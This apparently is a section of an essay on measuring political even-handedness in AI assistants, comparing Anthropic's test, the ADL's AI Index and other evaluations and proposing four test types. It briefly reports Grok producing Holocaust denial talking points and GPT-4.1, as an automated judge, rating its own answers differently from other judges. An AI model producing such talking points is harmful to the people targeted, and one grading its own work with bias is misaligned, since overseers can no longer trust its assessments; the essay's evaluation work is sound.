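In November 2025, Anthropic scored Grok 4 at 96% for even-handedness, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In January 2026, Grok came last of six assistants in the ADL's AI Index, with 21 out of 100 (Swindle, 2026, *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*).

The two tests may have used different versions of Grok. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with reasoning on and with xAI's system prompt. The ADL held its chats between August and October 2025, before Anthropic's test, but published its results after Anthropic did. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford of Our Time’* names the versions of the other five models but not of Grok. Grok 4 is the most likely version because it had been out since July.

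Even if both scores came from the same version of Grok, they don't contradict each other, because helping both sides equally with ordinary political tasks is different from arguing against hateful ideas. Grok did very well on the ADL's survey questions about Jews and Zionism, but Gizmodo reports that it scored zero on five of the Index's 15 tests.

Grok 4's low refusal rate could explain both results. The model refused almost nothing in Anthropic's test, which helps a model treat both sides equally. But the ADL lowered a model's score if it wrote talking points for Holocaust denial, and a model that seldom refuses is more likely to write them. The month Anthropic published its results, France opened an investigation into Grok over Holocaust denial in French, according to Swindle.

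The comparison shows that an assistant can score high for equal help and still handle extremist content badly. It doesn't show that the two usually conflict. Five developers had models in both tests, and the correlation between their two rankings is about −0.1, which is close to zero, though five cases are too few to conclude much. Meta's Llama 4 did poorly in both. Grok's last place on the Index doesn't show that it favours the right, because the Index isn't a comparison test. The ADL labels the Index a beta version.

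Both results are also out of date, and the later Grok 4.3 did much worse on equal help when Phan and colleagues tested it.

### Who should grade the answers

Developers have an interest in doing well on their own tests, and Goldfarb and colleagues compare this to companies auditing their own accounts. Anthropic's test is more credible than most because two competing models scored higher than Anthropic's own and outsiders can repeat the test. OpenAI published scores only for its own models.

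Forum AI is independent of the developers it tested, but it keeps its full flowcharts and test prompts private. This stops developers from training their models to pass, but also stops critics from repeating the test. A reasonable compromise would be to publish prompts after replacing them.

An automated judge can bring its own slant. When Promptfoo had four models judge the same answers, the average score ranged from 0.658 with Claude Opus 4 as judge to 0.718 with GPT-4.1. The judges' scores had correlations above 0.92, so they agreed well about which answers were further left but less well about where the centre was. GPT-4.1 rated its own answers as slightly more left-wing than the other judges did, which Promptfoo calls favouring itself, although a more left-wing score isn't clearly a more favourable one.

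Forum AI's choice of judges raises a similar concern. A Claude model judged neutrality, where Claude came a close second, and two GPT models checked facts, where GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin. This could easily be a coincidence, and Forum AI checked its judges against human experts, but it would still be worth repeating the fact-check with a judge from another company.

Experts can improve automated judges. In a test of how well judges spotted bad sources, one that followed the experts' rules agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two that wrote their own rules. But the test didn't measure neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues also tuned the first judge to copy experts, so it was bound to agree with experts more often. The researchers acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

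The public has to judge approval, since nobody else can say whether people feel fairly represented. The Post took its questions from an earlier study in which 10,000 Americans rated AI answers. Schaul reports that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position, which counts against the idea that users only want an assistant to agree with them. But the public is less suited to checking crime statistics. Raters who grade jokes should include both liberals and conservatives, because the two groups take offence at different jokes.

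The right grader therefore depends on the measure. An automated judge is adequate for counting refusals, which are fairly easy to spot. Fact-checkers should assess disputed claims, and people from both political sides should rate approval and harshness.

### The smallest set of tests

A tester can check all four definitions with four kinds of request:

| Request | What to report | Definition it checks |
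|---|---|---|
| Savage jokes about each side | The harshness of each joke, as well as the gap | Symmetric provocation |
| Speeches and essays for each side | The share of pairs with equal help, and the refusal rate | Refusal parity |
| Questions about values | Each side's approval, compared with the best rival answer | Viewpoint balance |
| Factual questions, half with answers that embarrass the left and half the right | Mistakes in each side's favour | Accuracy first |

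All four invented assistants pass the test of equal help, but they differ on the others. The refuser passes only that test, because it refuses 100% of requests. The insulter also passes on jokes, the presenter on approval, and the fact-checker on accuracy. The fact-checker does worse than the presenter on approval because it pleases one side much more than the other.

All four pass on equal help, so the other three tests would be enough to tell them apart. But a real assistant might meet two definitions, or none, and Llama 4 failed on equal help in a third of pairs. Four definitions allow 16 combinations of passes and failures, and three pass-or-fail tests can distinguish only eight. A tester who knows nothing about an assistant therefore needs at least four tests.

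Some of these tests already exist. Anthropic's test measures equal help, the survey by Stray and colleagues measures approval, and NewsBench measures accuracy, though its published results don't show which side the false claims favoured. The largest gap is the joke test. Anthropic grades humorous stories for craft, and Kim and colleagues counted refusals of jokes about social groups, so neither can show whether an assistant is equally harsh to both parties.
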